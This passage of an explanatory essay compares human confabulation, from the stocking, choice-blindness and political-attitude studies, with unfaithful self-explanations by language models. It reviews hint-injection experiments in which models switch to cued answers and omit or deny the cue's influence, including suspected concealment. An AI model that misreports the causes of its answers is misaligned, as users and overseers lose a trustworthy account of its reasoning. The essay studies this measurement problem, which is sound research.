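# Confabulated self-explanation in humans and language models

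## What confabulation is and how an explanation can be checked

Confabulation is giving a false or ungrounded explanation without intending to deceive. Doctors know it as a symptom of certain kinds of brain damage. Psychologists and philosophers also use the word when healthy people sincerely and confidently give reasons for a choice that something else caused. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give reasons for their answers when users ask, and experimenters can often show that those reasons leave out a factor that changed the answer. The human and machine explanations read much alike. Whether similar processes produce them is a separate question, as is whether methods that reduce bias in people also work on models. Answering either question requires a way to check a self-explanation, meaning a person's or a model's own account of why it chose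 or answered as it did.

### From the clinic to ordinary life

Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man whose memory is impaired by damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", though it has been 30 years. Asked how he came to have four children in four months, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. He believes both answers, though the second serves only to reconcile the first with his having four children.

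Confabulation is usually seen in people with memory disorders. The best known of these is probably Korsakoff's syndrome, which comes from a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) also lists conditions in which patients deny a disability. Some people with paralysis insist that they can move, and people with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. However, most patients with cortical blindness (blindness from damage to the brain's visual areas) neither deny it nor confabulate, according to the case report *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*.

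Few confabulations sound strange. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes MG, a patient waiting for a brain scan, who told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed admitting. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing because the story was so ordinary.

In the everyday sense, confabulation is still sincere but does not require brain damage. According to Bortolotti, people confabulate when they explain an attitude or a choice without access to key causes of it and do not realise that their explanation lacks support. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case that this is very common. A liar, unlike a confabulator, knows that the story is untrue.

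Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from confabulation, and Bortolotti does so with three imaginary shoppers. Each picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and, when asked why, says it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so she is mistaken about the stockings but is not confabulating. Roberto chose it because of its position, not its brightness, so he is confabulating. Swati also chose by position, but she took the question as a request for a good reason to buy stockings and gave one. Since all three give the same answer, telling them apart requires knowing what caused each choice. Swati's reading also matters for language models, because "Why did you choose (B)?" is just as ambiguous when a researcher asks a chatbot.

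### Omission, false citation and luck

Many medical definitions require a confabulation to be false. Bortolotti prefers to require only that the claim be ill-grounded, because a person with no access to the evidence may still be right by accident. Bernecker gives the example of a patient who cannot retrieve his age but happens to guess it. In Bernecker's view, the patient's answer does not causally depend, in the right way, on anything he has retained from the past. This argument concerns memory, but it extends fairly easily to reasons.

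Suppose Ana books a table at a Thai restaurant. She chose it partly for its low prices, but she would have gone elsewhere if a colleague hadn't mentioned it that morning. She has since forgotten the remark. Someone asks her why she chose the restaurant. If she says "it's cheap", she names a real cause but omits another. If she says "the service is quick" but never considered the service, she cites a false cause. If she says "I suppose somebody recommended it" only because people usually find restaurants that way, she cites a true cause by luck, since she would have said the same if nobody had mentioned it.

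A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output, so leaving out the colleague makes Ana's first answer less faithful. Calling it a confabulation would be harsh, because all explanations leave things out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers who study language models routinely mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. Citing a factor that had no effect is confabulation on any definition. A lucky hit, which is true but ungrounded, is also confabulation if being ungrounded is enough to qualify. It is the hardest fault to catch because checking whether the explanation is true won't reveal it.

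Lucky hits are easy to find in language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may accurately describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for such systems) because training taught it to say so, without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey therefore requires that a description be accurate and that it would have changed if the internal state had been different. This second requirement is very close to Bernecker's condition on memory.

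### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the sequence of tokens so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. It adds the new token to the end of the sequence and repeats the procedure, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes. A chatbot produces everything it writes this way, including any account of its own reasons.

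A model's context window is the text it can read while producing its next token. It holds the user's question, any instructions, and the model's earlier replies. So when a user asks why the model answered B, the model can reread the original question and its answer, just as anyone looking at the screen can.

When a model explains itself, it can draw on more than its own words, though people sometimes say otherwise. While processing each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each layer. The software stores some of the results (the "keys" and "values") for every past token, and later tokens draw on them through an operation called attention. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this store the "key-value memory". Having this store doesn't guarantee self-knowledge. According to *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026), a later computation can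 use only what was stored earlier or what is computed afresh when the question arrives.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. This text is in the context window when the model answers, so the answer can depend on it, though it may not. A model writes an after-the-fact explanation when asked for one after it has answered, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes such an explanation as a separate computation that starts from the given answer and may not involve whatever drove the decision. After-the-fact explanations are the closer match to the human experiments, because most of the reasons people give an experimenter also come after the fact.

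Researchers can get very different results depending on whether they read a model's reasoning or its final reply. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in questions to 12 openly available reasoning models and searched their output for words that refer to the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final replies. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young acknowledges that a keyword search is crude, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

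A model that did consult its earlier activations would be doing something like introspection, which means reporting an internal state by a route that depends on that state and not only on visible behaviour. Definitions vary in strictness. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only an accurate report with a causal link to the state, and they count a case in which Google's Gemini correctly judged its temperature to be low from the style of its own replies. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that prompts can easily mislead such judgements. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, models often reported a high temperature even though it was low. These judgements lack privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own states that an equally informed observer does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback*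 (2026) uses the stock example of hunger. You can know that you are hungry without watching yourself eat, while other people have to go by outward signs. Lindsey also excludes inferences from the model's own output. For checking explanations, the stricter standard seems right, because a careful reader could infer a model's reasons from the transcript as well as the model could.

Some evidence suggests that the internal route exists. Lindsey placed an out-of-place word, "bread", in a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked the model about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model answered that the word was intended. The visible text was the same, so the difference must have come from the activations. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and usually fail.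 The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access as mixed.

### The counterfactual test

How can anyone tell whether an explanation leaves out a real cause? The standard method is to change one factor, then check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. With invented numbers, and following the procedure that Young used, it goes like this:

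1. Put 100 multiple-choice questions to a model and record its answers.
2. Put the same questions again, each with a cue that ought not to settle the matter, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours a particular wrong option.
3. Count the answers that have moved to the option in the cue. Say there are 30.
4. Read the explanations of those 30 answers and count the ones that mention the professor. Say there are 3.

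The mention rate is 3/30, or 10%. It excludes the other 70 questions because the cue has no demonstrated effect on them for an explanation to report.

The 10% figure is too low if some of the 30 answers would have changed anyway. Models choose tokens with some randomness, so a second run without any cue will not exactly reproduce the first. Suppose that in such a run 10 answers change by chance to the option the cue would have named. Then the cue accounts for only about 20 of the 30 changes. If all 3 mentions belong to those 20, the corrected rate is 3/20, or 15%. In the extreme case, the cue has no effect, all 30 answers change by chance, and no explanation mentions the professor. The uncorrected test would then wrongly indicate that the model hid the cue's influence. The correction applies only to totals, so it cannot identify which 20 answers the cue changed.

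Chance can account for many of the switches to a hinted answer. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected problems that a model had got wrong and then got right after a hint towards the correct answer, without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. On one fresh attempt without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Chance is a particular problem when the hint is correct, since the model may well reach the right answer unaided. Young counts every switch to the hinted option without correcting for chance, although setting the temperature to zero removes much of the randomness. Eftekharizadeh subtracts the rate at which models choose the cued option without the cue. On 2,116 questions, that rate was about 22% for three small open models, and the cue added 64 to 68 percentage points. Their explanations attributed the answer to the cue in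 0.4 to 6.4% of cases, and chance could not plausibly explain so large a gap.

Experimenters cannot run the test on people in this form, because they cannot erase a participant's memory of the first answer before asking again. Instead, they give the cue to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another. Comparing the groups accounts for chance changes but does not show which participants the cue influenced, so a participant who denies being influenced may be right.

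The measured rate also depends on what counts as a mention. On the same 10,276 changed answers, Young obtained a rate of 82.6% with a procedure that began with keywords and 69.7% with a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A model may also mention the professor only to disagree. Qwen3-8B, the largest model Eftekharizadeh tested, mentioned the cue in 16.7% of explanations when it had resisted the cue and 3.1% when it had followed it. Yes-or-no counting also ignores how strongly a cue affected the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that correlates the size of the shift in the answer probabilities with whether the explanation mentions the altered feature.

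Zaman and Srivastava raise the more basic objection that a single chain of thought may omit the cue merely because it is incomplete. They sampled many chains for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the share of questions where one model mentioned it at least once rose to nearly 90% within 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when cues were hidden in formatting or data tags. The objection is fair, but a user normally sees only one explanation and doesn't benefit from a cause mentioned only in others.

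A low mention rate shows only that explanations omit a factor. To detect a false citation, a researcher has to change the factor that the explanation does cite. If a model attributes its answer to a date in the question, for example, the researcher can change the date and check whether the answer changes. To detect an explanation that is right only by luck, a researcher has to alter the internal state behind the answer, leave the visible text alone, and check whether the explanation changes to match. This is possible with models, though hardly ever with people, but the results are easy to misread. Eftekharizadeh edited the internal traces of the cue, and in the most promising case a control edit with scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. It remains unclear whether those explanations drew on the cue without naming it.

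### Whether a model can confabulate

The word "confabulation" is ambiguous when applied to machines, because some researchers use it for something unrelated to self-explanation. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it to mean a wrong factual answer that persists no matter how the conditions at the time of asking are varied, roughly because the model lacks the knowledge.

The deeper problem is sincerity, because Henry believes that he adopted his children, whereas a language model may not believe anything. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. Gemini said that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They see this as mimicry of the human reports in its training data, best understood as role play. Gemini may have been neither lying nor mistaken, like an actor who confesses to a murder on stage.

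One can say that a model confabulates without settling whether it has beliefs to be sincere about. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies terms such as "grounded" to models according to how their explanations relate to the facts, without making claims about inner experience. By the same approach, a model confabulates when it gives a false or ungrounded explanation of its own output and nothing in its instructions, training or reasoning text points to deception. Some cases are still hard to classify. Young takes the gap between reasoning texts and final replies as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. If that is right, "concealment" would be the better word, but a habit of brief replies would produce much the same gap.

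## The stocking experiment and biased multiple-choice prompts

Bortolotti's three imaginary shoppers have real counterparts in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They had tried and failed to manipulate the smell of the garments, and found by accident that people favoured the right-hand end of the row.

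From left to right, the pairs of stockings drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, which works out to 6, 9, 16 and 21 of the 52 people. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, take these percentages from Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 account. When interviewers asked for reasons, people talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if the interviewer might be mad.

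Fewer of those denials may have been false than the story suggests. If position had made no difference, shoppers would have chosen each pair about 13 times, and the two pairs on the right about 26 times in total. They chose those two 37 times, so position must have changed the choices of at least about 11 of the 52 shoppers. It may have changed more, but the other 41 could have been telling the truth. Nisbett and Wilson also suggest that some people may have denied the influence to avoid looking silly.

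Another of their experiments better shows how many people miss a real influence. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, hoping for "Tide". Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the cue had probably influenced, the same correction for chance that mention rates in language models need. The results ranged from 0, where nobody reported a real influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many students claimed to have been influenced as probably were.

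### Explanations from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories they mostly share with the rest of their culture, rather than by remembering the process that produced it. The knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its position on a table. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. He may have used his own memory of the party only to check quickly that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

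On this view, people will often explain themselves correctly because shared theories are often true, but an outsider who knows only the basic facts should be right just as often. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that prediction with a file on a woman applying to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials or said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Women who read the file rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen a file guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

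In the results below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with actual effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers correctly identified what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but the observers did equally well, at 0.98. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to what had actually affected them, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard requires privileged access, and it has become a common test for language models too.

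The figures are less decisive than they look because they compare group averages over only five details. Each woman read one version of the file, so the study can't show how the spilled coffee affected any particular reader's opinion, and the average would hide a reader who reported its effect correctly. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argue that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that denies people access to them. In the stocking study, for example, the influence of position is visible in the spread of 52 choices, but each shopper saw only her own. Smith and Miller also object to the statistical tests in several of the studies, and when they reanalyze the Bellows data, they find clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes.

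Calling the thesis unfalsifiable goes too far, because Nisbett and Wilson specify what would count against it, namely people who explain themselves better than observers can. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) cites three later studies that found such an advantage, which refutes the strongest form of the thesis.

Some of the other experiments are open to a simpler objection. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the data are undermined by demand characteristics, which are cues from which participants can infer what answer the experimenter expects. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The experimenter then apologised for the noise and asked whether it had affected their ratings. The noise had no detectable effect, but 55% of the students said that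 it had lowered at least one rating. They may have said so partly out of politeness, since the experimenter had just apologised. Nisbett and Wilson concede that expectations of this kind may have contributed. Such expectations could explain why people cited a cause that had no effect, but they don't explain the stocking experiment, where the interviewer's question practically invited people to say yes and they still said no.

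### Whether the shoppers were wrong

Newell and Shanks defend the shoppers more directly. People usually look along a row from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that these shoppers did. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair when it seems no worse, she will end up with the last pair, because they are all identical. Her rule concerns quality, so she is right to say that she chose on quality and not on position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

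If every shopper had followed this rule strictly, all of them would have chosen the rightmost pair, but only 40% did. The rule could still explain much of the effect, because shoppers who imagined small differences between the pairs would have spread their choices more widely. However, Newell and Shanks have no direct evidence that anyone used it. Nisbett and Wilson had guessed at a similar habit of "shopping around" before choosing.

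The cause of the preference is quite uncertain. Nakajima and colleagues found that customers in a Japanese cafeteria and in supermarkets also favoured the right, but they cite a Californian supermarket study in which shoppers took 52% of items from the middle of three rows. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to pick up goods with the other hand. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63% from the leftmost. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kühberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports that the rightward preference appears only in one specific spatial arrangement. It also reports that people can predict the preference if they have enough help in imagining the situation, which casts doubt on the claim that position has no place in people's theories of shopping.

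If Newell and Shanks are right, the typical shopper chose the pair that looked best to her and was wrong only in thinking that the identical stockings differed. Nisbett and Wilson thought she chose by position and invented a reason. The experiment's results fit both explanations.

Another difficulty is that the stockings were identical, so any reason that cited a difference between them was bound to be wrong. One commentator on Newell and Shanks calls this set-up "a virtual invitation to confabulation" and compares it to judging human colour vision by how well people see colours in poor light. People might introspect very well when they do have reasons. But they often choose between things that are almost equally good, and they usually have an explanation then too.

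The article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have misread the study in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision, when its proper object is the decision process itself. They also confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back. The first point is persuasive. A shopper may know that she is comparing the sheerness of two stockings without knowing why the second looks sheerer. The second point has less force against the 1977 paper, in which Nisbett and Wilson state that the studies cannot show that people could never be accurate. They write that testing this would mean interrupting people in the middle of a decision.

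However, this defense of introspection does little to support self-explanation. Someone who asks "why did you choose that one?" usually wants to know what made the difference, and a retailer deciding where to put the stockings certainly does. At least some of the shoppers left out something that had made the difference and sincerely denied its influence when asked, though they may still have had some idea of what they were thinking.

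### When every example has the answer (A)

Multiple-choice questions allow a similar experiment on language models. Users often write a few-shot prompt, which puts a few solved examples before a question to show the model what kind of answer they want. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The pattern made the models more likely to choose (A), and in their chains of thought they justified that answer on other grounds without mentioning the pattern.

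The multiple-choice test is fairer than the stocking experiment in one respect. Its questions had correct answers, so a model had real reasons available and was not bound to say something false. But a run of (A)s is some evidence about the next answer, and a student who noticed it in an exam might sensibly guess (A) when stuck. The model is therefore less at fault for following the pattern than for attributing its answer to something else.

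Zaman and Srivastava ran a similar experiment on three small open models. They marked the correct option in each example with black squares. In the real question, they put the same mark beside a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. In other versions, the prompt contained a data tag giving the answer or a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured it. They looked only at questions where the model switched to the suggested option. For every model, task and type of hint, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint, and nearly all did when the hint was black squares or a data tag. The exact figures are unreliable, because the language model that judged the explanations found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found. Even so, the models seem to have mentioned the black squares about as rarely as the shoppers mentioned position.

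### Mention rates in reasoning models

Reasoning models might mention more of what influences their answers, because developers train them to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time, whereas Young found a rate of 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to the design of the hints, the version of the model and the criteria for counting a mention.

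*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a third figure for the same model, 32.3%. Mehta tested 11 models in December 2025, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 43.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

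These percentages include trials in which the model ignored the hint, so they are not comparable with Young's. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, although the tag had not changed the answer.

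In Mehta's main experiment, models gave the hinted wrong answer in 1,281 of 5,788 trials (22%), and in 382 of those they didn't mention the hint. Every response acknowledged a hint in the trials where Mehta had told models to look for hints and report them, so all 382 came from the other 3,819 trials and make up 10% of those. That rate is a serious problem, but it is much lower than the 80% or so of contextual influences that Mehta claims go unreported. The count of mentions is also rough, because Mehta's software searched for phrases such as "note that", which can appear in an explanation of anything.

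After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of the ordinary trials, the model confirmed that it had seen the hint. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. That doesn't follow, because the model could have found the hint by rereading the original question. Mehta also concedes that models may have said yes because the follow-up question suggested it. Adair and Spinner make the same complaint about the human studies.

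Mehta classes 317 of the 382 silent cases as denials on the follow-up question, although only about 33 replies in the relevant trials denied seeing a hint. Most of the 317 may have admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had influenced them. If so, the models behaved much like the shoppers, who could see where the stockings lay but denied that position had affected their choice.

Telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the mention rate by an insignificant 1.1 percentage points. Telling them to check for hints and report them raised it to 100% in the main experiment and to between 85% and 90% with a wider range of hints. But models given this instruction also reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials where the questions contained none. In a separate comparison, they followed misleading hints in 53.2% of trials with the instruction, compared with 29.5% without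 it. The word-association students also erred in both directions, reporting anywhere from none to 244% of the real number of influences.

How often models acknowledge a hint depends a good deal on its type. Young's models did so most often when using the hint would break a rule: 79.4% of the time for hints that presented the answer as improperly obtained information and 77.7% for hints that exposed the grading. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that relied on social pressure, including appeals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user regardless of the merits. In Mehta's tests, a remark that a usually correct user believed the answer was B drew the models to that answer in 45.5% of trials, more than any other hint, and they mentioned it in 43.6%. A claim that 87% of people had chosen B swayed them in only 9.1%.

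In Young's study, mention rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models, with no strong relationship to size. The three figures for DeepSeek-R1 alone differ so much that it makes little sense to quote a model's mention rate without the type of hint and the way mentions were counted.

### Whether silence about a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Many researchers would call a chain of thought unfaithful if it never mentions a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the reasoning may still have helped produce the answer, and they offer several tests of this besides the repeated sampling.

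In the simplest test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and let the model answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning had affected the original answer. Among chains that never mentioned the hint, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time for one small model with the black squares. With two larger models, the figure reached 72% for black squares but was near zero for data tags in all but one case. So the results depend heavily on the hint, and in many settings most answers stayed the same without the reasoning.

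Another test adjusts the model to make it unlearn a single step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the silent chains contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. The test cannot show that the written reasoning led the model to the hinted answer, because it works only on questions where the model gives that answer even without writing any reasoning.

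The most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can act. It may push the model straight to an answer, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Write *p*(question, reasoning) for the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are:

- Direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)
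- Indirect effect = *p*(original question, reasoning written under the hint) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

In a made-up example, a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25.

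With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. With the black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger than the direct effect. With the data tags, which state the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, and the written reasoning looks much more like an after-the-fact justification.

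A positive indirect effect shows that the reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't show that a reader learns why the model answered as it did. The hint can slant the argument that leads the model to its answer, while the reader sees only the argument. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the usual test fairly measures whether models report a hint that changed their answer. They object to calling every omission unfaithful, and they are right. A finding that 80% of explanations are unfaithful should usually be restated as a finding that 80% left out the hint. But anyone who relies on a chain of thought to reveal improper influences needs to know about the hint, and its absence from the reasoning is still poor evidence that it had no effect.

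Newell and Shanks defend the shoppers in almost the same way. In their account, position affects the order in which a shopper compares the pairs, the order affects which pair seems best, and she truthfully reports that it seemed best. On this account, her explanation leaves out the effect of position but gives a real reason for her choice. Researchers can test this kind of account in a model by moving its reasoning from one prompt to another. To do the same with a shopper, they would have to take the impressions she formed at one table and give them to her at another.

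## Choice blindness in people and in language models

Psychologists can test a person's self-explanation by asking her to explain a choice she never made. For example, an interviewer could hand a shopper the stockings she rejected and ask why she picked them. If she gives a reason that fits only those stockings, her explanation is false. The original stocking experiment could not show that any particular person's explanation was false. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, mostly at Lund University in Sweden, ran an experiment of this kind with photographs of faces. Participants often failed to notice that the experimenter had swapped their choice for the option they had rejected, and the researchers named this failure choice blindness.

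### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. A trial with a swap went like this:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, and the participant pointed to the more attractive face. Behind each photograph was a hidden card showing the other face.
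2. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve.
3. The participant picked up the card, which showed the rejected face, and explained the choice.

Each participant judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter made a swap in three of them. Some people had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others took as long as they liked. Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, so the results cover the other 118 people and their 354 swaps.

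Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) as they happened, counting any sign that something had gone wrong. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Even with doubtful cases included, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps in total. Unlimited time made people somewhat more likely to notice, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% were confident that they would have spotted such a swap.

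Some of the participants' explanations were certainly false, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised her dark hair. Others were certainly about the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many more, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either photograph. So people who miss the swap don't always give a false explanation, because they can still remember a real reason for their choice.

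### Explanations of real and swapped choices

Blind raters could not tell explanations of real choices from explanations of swapped ones by how emotional, detailed or certain they were. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared them more closely, recording another 80 people and analysing 391 explanations, 228 of real choices and 163 of swapped choices that nobody had challenged. One participant praised the "evenly sized irises" of a face they had chosen, and another praised the "generous nose" of a face they had rejected.

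The researchers counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter and types of word, among other features. Only two measures differed between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices people had not made, and only when the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in the others, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and neither is statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

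Johansson and colleagues had already raised the possibility, as a "radical reading", that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting needs arguing for. The evidence doesn't establish this. Anyone holding a photograph can answer "why did you choose her?" by describing what is attractive about the face. Such answers would sound alike whether or not the person had chosen that face, and on ordinary trials many of them could still be true. The comparison does show that fluency, detail and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. The same caution applies to a chatbot's explanations, which are nearly always fluent.

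### Jam, tea and politics

Perhaps people don't care much which stranger's face they prefer. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) moved the experiment to a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. After the shopper sampled both products, the experimenter quietly turned both jars over, so when the shopper tasted the "chosen" jam again, it was really the other one.

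Shoppers objected immediately to about 14% of the swaps. The total detected was about a third, including swaps that shoppers later said they had noticed and those where they remarked only that the sample now seemed stronger or sweeter. Even with flavors as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. Half the participants had been promised the product they chose as a gift, which ought to have made them more careful. The promise made no difference to detection with jam, and with tea, participants who had been promised the gift detected fewer swaps (20%, against 46% without the gift).

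Choice blindness also occurs with moral opinions, even though people have often formed them before a study begins. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate moral statements on a nine-point scale and then explain their ratings. The researchers reversed the wording of two statements but kept the ratings, so someone who had agreed with a claim now appeared to agree with its opposite. Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversals for general principles and nearly half for current issues. Even when ratings were at the ends of the scale, 31% of the reversals went undetected. Strandberg (2020) recounts in *The malleability of political attitudes* that the group later used false feedback to get Americans to express less polarised views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump around the 2016 US presidential election.

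*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) followed people for a week. In the first experiment, 140 people marked on a line how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals, such as returning schools to state control. The software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the experimenter then went over those two and two unaltered answers with them. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm each answer, while the other half also had to give their reasons. All of them could change an answer by pressing a button. Participants let 52% of the altered answers stand, and 50% in a second experiment with 232 people.

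Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and then about a week later. Where people had accepted an altered answer, 73% of the ratings made a few minutes later were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original rating, as were 41% of those made after a week. For proposals where the software had not altered the answer, the figures were 11% and 12%. The second experiment gave similar results.

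These percentages exaggerate the effect of altering an answer, because people who accept the change tend to be less sure of their opinion to begin with. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones avoids this problem. On the 100-point scale, altering an answer moved later ratings by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. A modest effect remained after a week, with shifts of roughly 5 and 7 points.

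Defending an altered answer seemed to strengthen the effect. Among people who accepted one, those who gave reasons moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it, and most of this extra shift lasted the week. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to sway. Across all altered answers, accepted or corrected, giving reasons added only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. In the second experiment, people who accepted an altered answer did not shift more if they had argued for longer. Among people who corrected one, those who spent longer on it did shift more towards it, but that time included making the correction. The evidence that defending an answer changes minds beyond the effect of accepting it is therefore only suggestive, though it fits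 older findings on attitude change after people write essays against their own views.

### Misreporting a choice or changing it

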